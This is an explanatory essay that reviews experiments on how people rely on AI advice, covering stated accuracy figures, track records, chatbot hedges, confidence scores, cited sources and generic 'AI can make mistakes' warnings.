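The useful comparison is between the model's accuracy and your own, since advice is worth accepting when its source is more reliable than you are. Suppose you think you are right 80% of the time and read that a model is right 95% of the time. You then learn that the true figures are 60% for you and 80% for the model. The model is less accurate than you thought, but its lead over you has grown from 15 points to 20.

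The one exception was people who had read 90%, then saw the model score 55%, and had scored even lower themselves. They did not follow the model significantly more. The large gap between its stated and observed accuracy may have made them doubt it altogether. The first experiment also had no group that skipped the feedback screen, so part of the rise could have come from growing familiarity with the task. The third experiment avoids this problem because it compared groups that had seen different scores.

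These results may not conflict with the preference for humans after an algorithm errs, because the speed-dating participants saw a summary instead of a series of mistakes and could still overrule the model on any date. Seeing the two scores side by side may also have made the model's lead obvious. The form of feedback could matter a good deal. He and colleagues describe an earlier study by Green and colleagues in which people received feedback on each decision about loans or about defendants awaiting trial. They could not judge their own accuracy and did not adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed.

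He and colleagues tested whether people under-use accurate systems because they don't understand percentages. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure with a comparison, such as "about as reliable as the five-day weather prediction". The other comparisons were with a Covid vaccine and the punctuality of French trains.

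Neither the accuracy figure nor the comparisons had a significant effect on reliance. People who rated themselves as good with numbers relied on the system about as much as people who didn't. The comparisons may have made decisions worse, since the group shown them got 48% of the decisions right, against 54% for the group given advice alone and 55% for the group given the plain figure. A follow-up in which 248 people saw all three comparisons found no benefit either.

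A stated accuracy of 75% had no effect in the loan study, which fits the speed-dating results, where 60% and 70% had the same effect as no figure. People probably assume a system has some level of accuracy when nobody gives them a number, so they learn little from a number close to that assumption. The loan study therefore doesn't show that people ignore accuracy figures. Its groups of about 90 people were also much smaller than those in the speed-dating experiment, which had roughly 400 people at each accuracy level.

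He and colleagues infer that people relied on the system too little because they overestimated themselves. The system was right in 7 of the 10 cases and participants in 5.2 on average, so most would have done better by always accepting its advice. But He and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied that question directly in *Knowing About Knowing* and concluded that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance.

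Overconfidence can explain only part of the result. About half of the participants' mistakes came from rejecting correct advice, and the other half from agreeing with the system when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy and agreement imply that they agreed with nearly 80% of its wrong answers and only about 65% of its right ones. The same applications may have misled both them and the system. If so, a better understanding of its average accuracy would not have helped them spot its errors.

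### Beliefs after every answer

The benchmark so far has depended on a guess about *n*. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, estimated *n* for each person. Their 240 American participants used a simulated assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. Each task had ten questions, and the order of the tasks varied. Participants either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

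Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 70% and would move to 73% after a right answer and 64% after a wrong one. They are treating their starting belief as if it came from ten trials with seven right answers, because one more right answer would make 8 out of 11 (73%) and one more wrong answer would make 7 out of 11 (64%). The researchers used these answers to work out how far each person's belief should move after every result.

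Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only 52% as far as they should have. Other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave 47% to 49%. If someone holds a belief of 90% as firmly as if it came from 20 trials, one error should lower it to about 86%. A person who moved half as far would stop at about 88%. Noise in people's hypothetical answers may explain part of the shortfall, because it makes their response look weaker than it is, but the noise would have to be severe to explain all of it.

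People therefore seem to update too little after single answers, yet the speed-dating participants moved a long way from a figure based on 500 cases. The two results rest on different standards. Biswas and colleagues compared people with their own starting beliefs, while the figure of 500 is valid only if a published accuracy carries over perfectly to new cases. People could treat published figures as weak evidence and still be slow to revise their beliefs. They may also respond more to one summary of 20 answers than to the same answers one at a time.

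People can react more strongly to failures than to successes without being biased. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people used a monitoring system to find faulty items on a simulated production line. They received feedback but no accuracy figure. Their trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, but failures affected it more than successes did. Bayes' rule predicts this for any system that people already think is good. For example, if someone believes a system is 90% accurate and gives that belief the weight of 20 trials, a success raises the estimate by about half a percentage point and a failure lowers it by more than four.

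Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The researchers count this as an error because they think a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since participants used the same assistant throughout, and a system that does one job badly may well do another badly too. The carry-over did mislead them here, because the experimenters had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task.

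People's starting beliefs also depended on their general willingness to trust automation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of this willingness went with an initial estimate about 8 points higher. Two users who are shown the same accuracy figure, or none, can therefore start with quite different expectations.

Participants handed over more questions when they thought the AI was accurate and fewer when they were confident in themselves, but both effects were gradual. With self-confidence held constant, each 10-point increase in how accurate they thought the AI was raised the odds of handing over a question by about 21%. At that rate, someone who hands over half the questions when they think the AI is 50% accurate would hand over about 68% if they thought it was 90% accurate. If they expected to get 60% right themselves, they should hand over none in the first case and all in the second.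 So even with accurate beliefs about the AI, participants would often have made the wrong choice about whether to rely on it.

### Early errors and late ones

People often judge a system differently depending on when its errors occur, though the order shouldn't matter if its accuracy is constant. Three wrong answers followed by seven right ones are the same evidence as the reverse. In their review of earlier work, Biswas and colleagues report that classic experiments by Hogarth and Einhorn found that either early or late evidence can dominate, depending on how it is presented. The review also cites evidence that first impressions of AI systems affect later reliance, but studies that follow people's beliefs from trial to trial tend to find that people give more weight to the latest results.

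*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) gives some indirect support to the idea that early errors do the most damage. Across 234 participants, a debugging exercise meant to help people judge when to rely on an AI system lowered their reliance instead of making it more appropriate. The researchers suggest that people saw the system's weaknesses too early. But this is not good evidence about order, because seeing the same weaknesses halfway through might have lowered reliance just as much.

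Giving more weight to recent results makes sense when a system may have changed. If a chatbot's developer updates it after five wrong answers and it then gets five right, its overall record of 50% probably understates its current accuracy. If nothing has changed, giving recent results more weight is a mistake because it discounts earlier results that are equally informative. Users of commercial systems often cannot tell whether the system has changed.

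### Systems that change, or only seem to

People are not very good at noticing changes in reliability. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, trust ratings stayed flat whether the aid improved or declined. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, report that in their earlier study, a system improved, stayed the same or got worse over three rounds. This variation had no significant effect, so they dropped it from their later experiments and kept accuracy at 80%.

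Participants then perceived changes in accuracy that had not happened. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. They saw three rounds of 30 images and estimated the system's accuracy after each round. Their estimates fell between the first round and the third. In the second experiment, 144 people reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and their estimates rose with every round. The third experiment repeated the second with 94 students and varied the order of the passages. Estimates rose again, so the particular order of the system's errors did not cause the rise.

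Participants could easily see whether a photograph contained a face or a passage was about history, so they didn't need to be given the right answers. The researchers excluded anyone who often failed to spot the system's errors or its correct answers. The remaining participants recognised most individual errors but still formed a false impression of a trend.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how objective the tasks were. A box around something that isn't a face is an obvious mistake, and people may remember such mistakes. The text system also highlighted the words behind each decision, and people may gradually have come to accept its reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the tasks also differed in material, length and the kind of output people saw.

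The paper's abstract goes further and reports that correcting the system's mistakes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when answers were objectively right or wrong. The first experiment supports this only weakly. People who redrew the boxes were more likely than people who only marked answers as right or wrong to think the system had got worse, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust or their accuracy estimates.

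These misperceptions are a problem for the simple formula, which uses the actual number of right answers a person saw. Someone who remembers 16 right answers out of 20 as 14 will reach the wrong estimate even if they weigh the evidence perfectly. A running count on the screen would remove this error, but people would still find it hard to decide how much weight to give a stated accuracy figure.

### False alarms and misses

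A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between kinds of error, which matters a great deal to people who operate alarms and inspection systems. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts, of which 50 are faulty. A system that never raises an alarm is useless, but it is 95% accurate because it is right about the 950 sound parts. A system that flags all 50 faulty parts and 50 sound ones is also 95% accurate, and it finds every fault with 50 unnecessary inspections.

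Engineers therefore use two more measures. Recall is the share of faulty parts that the system flags. It is 0% for the silent system and 100% for the one that raises alarms. Precision is the share of flagged parts that are faulty. It is 50% for the system that raises alarms and undefined for the silent one.

Experience can mislead operators about both systems. If they inspect only flagged parts, half the alarms from one system will be false, and they may conclude that it is right half the time. They will see no errors from the silent system until customers return faulty parts. In this case the observed record is a worse guide than the stated figure, because what operators see depends on what the system flags.

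People judging hypothetical systems seem to mind misses more than false alarms. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay and colleagues that asked whether systems for four applications, including electricity monitoring and location tracking, were good enough. Respondents generally gave recall more weight than precision, though the balance varied with the application. They did not experience the false alarms, and someone who has to stop work for each one might judge differently.

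Whether an operator should respond to an alarm depends on the system's precision and on the costs of inspections and missed faults, not on overall accuracy. When the system flags 100 parts, each alarm has a 50% chance of being real, so inspecting the part is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than twice as much as an inspection. In that case, an operator who starts to ignore the alarms because half of them are false would be making a mistake.

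## Chatbot answers that say they are unsure

Unlike an accuracy figure or a track record, a hedge can show people which of a chatbot's answers to reject, but only if hedged answers are wrong more often than the others. In a well-known experiment on chatbot hedges, the researchers made sure that hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

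Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer. Participants could use any resources, including web search. One group of 114 worked without AI. The other three groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional search tool called "AI system A". The answers really came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the team picked questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

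The three groups differed only in how the answers began. The first group (104 people) saw a plain "Yes" or "No". In the second group (92 people), half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third group (94 people), half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The team chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged and unhedged answers were equally likely to be right.

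| Measure | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Rating of its trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
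| Reported doing their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

The figures are estimates that allow for differences between participants and between questions. People working alone gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time. Seeing unhedged AI answers raised this by about 22 percentage points, and the first-person hedges reduced that increase by 6 points.

Compared with no hedge, the first-person hedge significantly lowered agreement, confidence in the AI's answers and willingness to use the system, and it raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller, non-significant effects on agreement, confidence and accuracy. Neither hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was.

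The three groups with AI did not differ significantly in how much they checked, but people in the first-person group checked hedged answers more, reporting a web search for 34% of them and 23% of unhedged ones. These reports may be unreliable, because participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but opened a link for only 31 to 35%. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people read the list of links and counted that as reading the sources.

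No group with AI was more accurate than the group without it. The AI was right half the time, which is no better than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions. Participants should have ignored it, but they had no way of knowing this. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers got 33% of the questions right, compared with 65% for people working alone.

### Why the two wordings differed

Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person messages engage readers more, as earlier research on persuasion found. Participants' comments suggest another reason. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% versus 41%).

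People have reason to doubt every answer from a weak system, but a hard question is a reason to doubt only the answer to that question. Participants' behaviour roughly fits this distinction. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal hedge had more effect on the answers that contained it, lowering agreement from 85% to 71%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 80% to 73%.

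The first-person hedges therefore seem to have worked mainly as a general warning about the system. People who saw these hedges got 76% of the questions with hedged answers right and 74% of the others, while people who saw no hedges got 64% right. This explanation is tentative, because some of the comparisons are exploratory and the two wordings differed significantly only in how willing people were to use the system.

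### When a hedge is useful

Random hedges raised accuracy in this experiment because people trusted a poor system too much, so almost anything that made them more sceptical would have helped. With a better system, the same hedges could lower accuracy. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, random first-person hedges would lower overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. The threshold is about 57% for the impersonal hedge, which reduced accuracy more when the AI was right.

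Hedges can help even when a system is usually right, if they are more common on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 open questions, gets 80 right and hedges 25 of its answers. The table compares hedges that appear mostly on wrong answers with hedges that appear at random.

| | Informative hedge | Uninformative hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 10 right, 15 wrong | 20 right, 5 wrong |
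| Unhedged answers | 70 right, 5 wrong | 60 right, 15 wrong |
| User's score after accepting everything | 80 | 80 |
| User's score after replacing hedged answers with their own, which are right 60% of the time | 85 | 75 |
| User's score after looking up every hedged answer | 95 | 85 |

Users behave the same way in both columns, but the informative hedge produces 10 more correct answers in each of the last two rows. With the uninformative hedge, users who trust their own judgement on the hedged questions get 5 fewer answers right, because they replace answers that are right 80% of the time with ones that are right 60% of the time. Looking up the hedged answers still helps, but no more than looking up 25 answers at random, and a fixed warning has the same limit.

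The benefit also depends on the user having a better alternative to the chatbot's answer. If the questions that are hard for the chatbot are also hard for the user, who would get only 40% of them right, replacing the 25 answers gains nothing even when the hedge is informative.

### What people infer from a model's wording

How confidently an answer is worded strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The reported shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller differences mean little, such as the one between "I'm fairly sure it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%).

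*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's impressions with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which chatbots do not normally display. The 301 participants saw questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

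The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

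| | Calibration error: model's own confidence | People, usual wording | People, matched wording | Discrimination: model's own confidence | People, usual wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With the models' usual explanations, people were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was a fairly good guide. People also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The team picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which gave hard ones more weight. GPT-4o mini got 85% right in a large trivia sample but only 63% in the experiment, so someone who expected 85% would have looked overconfident despite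 being right about the larger sample. The effect was smaller for the other two models, whose accuracy fell by 8 points and 1 point. The choice of questions also does not explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest contained only the answer and the phrase about certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

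The "matched" figures in the table include only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Matching closed between 35% and 65% of the gap in discrimination between people and models. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 65% instead of 69%, which closes a little over a third of the gap.

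The prompts also changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. One explanation began by doubting answer A and ended by giving D as the correct answer. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their original explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, and the improvement was similar.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can correctly lower your confidence in an answer to 40%, but that answer is still the better choice if your best alternative has a 33% chance of being right. The matched wording would have been more useful to people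 who could look things up or ask an expert.

### Confidence scores and highlighted words

A percentage seems more precise than a hedge, and people could use it to apply a simple rule, accepting an answer when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged the sentiment of texts and answered questions with an AI's help. Showing them the AI's confidence as a number made their answers more accurate.

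Highlighting low-confidence information can make people much more accurate when that information is wrong. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants did research with an AI search tool. On two routine tasks, the tool was mostly reliable, and highlighting its confidence made little difference to accuracy. On a third task, chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, 26% of participants were right without highlighting, 53% when the tool highlighted low-confidence information, and 58% when it highlighted both high- and low-confidence information. This is close to a best case, because the highlighting marked the information that would mislead people.

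In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy from showing people uncertainty information. They did not select for good confidence estimates. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

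Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, although it was meant to encourage caution. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without raising agreement. Scores for each step also made people check less, apparently because they used the scores instead of searching the web or opening links. This would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

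People also disagree about what a percentage means. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. If an answer with five claims has a score of 80%, the first group would think the answer is probably correct, while the second would expect one claim to be false.

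High confidence in a wrong answer damaged interviewees' trust and would have discouraged them from using the system again, but they did not much mind low confidence in a right answer. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. People who give up on it after one such error make much the same mistake as the forecasters who abandoned a better algorithm.

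### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An answer with no hedge or score still contains other cues. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noticed that they judged its answers by the explanations, the sources and any contradictions. The team then tested these cues on 308 Americans, who answered eight two-option factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

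| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When shown only the answer, people agreed with Theta more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, and the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People agreed more with right answers than with wrong ones only in the versions with sources.

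Sources helped even though most people didn't open them. Participants clicked at least one link in 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even people who clicked got 63% of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

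Contradictions were an even better sign of error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. That drop is much too small, since anyone who noticed such a contradiction had good reason to reject the answer. It also rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

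An explanation may be persuasive because it presents only one side. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Some people had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an explanation from a language model told to justify the detail. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time, and people with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. People could check the detail against the paragraphs, whereas most of the explanations were arguments that it was correct.

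### Whether models hedge at the right times

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models hedge more when they are wrong. They used a small model, trained on people's ratings of hedging phrases, to convert the wording of models' answers into confidence scores. They then measured discrimination, counting a refusal to answer as zero confidence. On this measure, the informative hedge in the table of 100 answers would score 81% and the uninformative one 50%.

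When the researchers simply asked the questions, GPT-5 mini's wording scored 76% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but only 54% and 57% on two other sets. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised the scores to 81%, 60% and 67%. The same instruction raised the scores of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, from 51–57% to 62–71%. Models' default hedges can be almost uninformative, but adding a sentence to the prompt can make them considerably more informative.

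A model might also use hedges in its own consistent way. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, people would misunderstand it at first but could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They asked each question repeatedly and treated a statement as confident if the model's other answers rarely contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedge.

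The average confidence behind different hedges was similar, and the confidence behind a given hedge changed from task to task. If you used what each of GPT-5's hedges meant on one set of questions to predict its confidence on another set, you would be off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 11 on new questions from the same set.

Most models ranked hedges in a similar order across tasks, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a category. Without that category, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedges therefore seems to be more informative than which hedge it uses. Even a hedge that matched this kind of confidence perfectly would miss some errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

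People and models also attach different levels of certainty to the same words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people assign to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They found that models are often less uncertain than a person would be when using a word like "possible". As the paper's title suggests, a model can also use a confident phrase like "very likely" when it is uncertain.

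In seven of eight tests, the meanings people give these phrases still predicted better than chance whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 was right. In the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on a set of maths problems, they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues got better predictions by giving each phrase a value based on how often the model was right when using that phrase. A developer could use these values to correct a model's wording, but a reader cannot make that correction from a single "possible".

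Readers also differ in how they interpret expressions of confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages how likely an AI seemed to think its answer was correct. People gave a lowest and a highest value for each expression, and the two were 22 to 29 points apart on average, depending on the language. Japanese speakers gave lower values than others to the most confident expressions, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident ones. A hedge that is well calibrated in one language could therefore mislead readers in another.

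Asking models for percentages avoids some of this vagueness, but the percentages may be less well calibrated than hedges. In multiple-choice tests, Terranova and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. Tao and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 mini's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as its hedges did. These findings are compatible because a model's percentages can separate right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) without matching how often it is right (calibration). For example, a model that gave 95% confidence to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly. A user who had learned the pattern could reject every error, but one who took 85% at face value would probably accept them all.

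## Notices that AI can make mistakes

Most chatbots permanently display a short notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Developers can add one without knowing which answers are wrong, so it is much easier to provide than a hedge that varies with each answer. Because it doesn't show which answers are wrong, it can only make users warier in general or prompt them to check. Lower trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions, and some warnings have changed how people respond to AI without lowering their trust in it.

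### Why a constant warning cannot sort answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A user who would get half of them right on their own accepts 90 of the chatbot's answers without looking closely. Of those 90, 72 are right and 18 are wrong. The user answers the other 10 questions themselves and gets 5 right, for a total score of 77.

Now suppose a notice makes the user warier, so they accept only 70 answers. If they are equally wary of every answer, they accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and get 15 of the other 30 questions right themselves. Their score falls to 71. They have rejected 4 more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones, and 80% of the answers they accept are right, as before.

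The same wariness helps if the chatbot is less accurate than the user. With a chatbot that gets 30 out of 100 questions right, accepting 70 answers instead of 90 raises the user's score from 32 to 36.

A notice that prompts users to check answers is useful even when the chatbot is good. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who looks up 20 at random and accepts the rest will correct 4 errors on average, for a score of 84. The score rises to 90 if the user instead looks up the 20 answers that seem most doubtful and half of those are wrong. In that case, the user relies on their own knowledge, not the notice, to choose which answers to check.

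The notice also contains very little information, because "AI can make mistakes" is true of a chatbot that is right 60% of the time and of one that is right 99% of the time. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, while only 2% thought it never does.

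### Longer warnings about health advice

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer, more specific warning works better than the standard one. The preregistered experiment divided 500 American participants into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four groups, 384 people in total, did not see the notice but first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of using language models. Each card also gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it.

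These 384 people were split into four groups that read different cards. Some groups read about general risks of language models, and others read about risks specific to health. In one exchange adapted from the general list, a user asks how to prepare for starting a family with their partner, and the AI assumes that the partner is a husband. Two of the groups also read cards explaining why models err, for instance because they generate text from probabilities and often can't trace it to a source.

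Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information, their comfort using it for five kinds of task, and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 with the standard notice and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who read the cards would trust AI less than a randomly chosen person who saw the notice about 62% of the time. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. Explaining why models err seemed to lower trust a little further (*d* = −0.21), but this effect was not statistically significant.

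The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' prediction. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither health-specific wording nor the explanation of why models err detectably changed confidence.

It is unclear whether the lower trust was justified, because the researchers chose examples for the cards in which the AI's answers were bad. Participants learned what failures look like but not how common they are. One objected that the AI in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used". Participants may have reacted like the forecasters who lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. Every group also received a warning, so the experiment does not show whether the standard notice itself has an effect.

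### Who lost trust, and for which tasks

Before reading the cards, participants answered two quiz questions, on what a language model is and how to treat the information it gives. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those with the lowest quiz scores trusted AI the most and were the most confident about when to rely on it. The cards narrowed both gaps. If each correct answer changes the effect by the same amount, the reported figures imply that the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong and by about 0.1 among people who got both right.

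By the same rough calculation, confidence about when to rely on AI fell by about 0.6 points in the first group and rose by about 0.3 in the second. The average may therefore have stayed flat because two opposite changes offset each other, and both could be improvements. People who know little about language models have less reason to be confident that they can tell when to use one. But Zhou and colleagues measured only how confident people felt, not whether they made better choices about when to rely on AI.

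These results came from exploratory tests of several personal characteristics. The result for confidence remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the result for trust does not. A third finding, that the cards lowered confidence most among people who dislike effortful thinking, is also not significant after the correction.

The effect also depended on the task. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and an ordinary search engine, and the researchers took the difference. The cards shifted people towards search for medical questions and for help managing a condition or impairment, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. The shift for therapeutic support was similar but not quite significant. The cards made little difference for healthy living or for emotional companionship, the one task for which every group preferred the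 language model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cards mattered more for tasks where factual accuracy is the main concern. People who want company may care more about getting an immediate reply without being judged.

In written comments, many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely explained what they would verify or how. Some thought the risks applied mainly to other people. Others misunderstood the examples. One participant thought a card about privacy meant that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

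### Spotting false answers

Zhou's participants did not have to accept or reject any answers. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, came closer to testing how notices affect such decisions, and its result is probably the best evidence for short notices. Each of the 419 participants read 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six contained a blatant one. Half the participants also saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

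| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy of true answers (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Rated accuracy of subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Rated accuracy of blatantly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtly false answers that people rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly false answers that people rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left the ratings of true ones unchanged. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because the same warning on every answer can help people tell true from false if it makes them think harder about each one. Some of the fabrications were easy to catch that way, such as an answer that changed a colour from white to "a brilliant shade of neon green".

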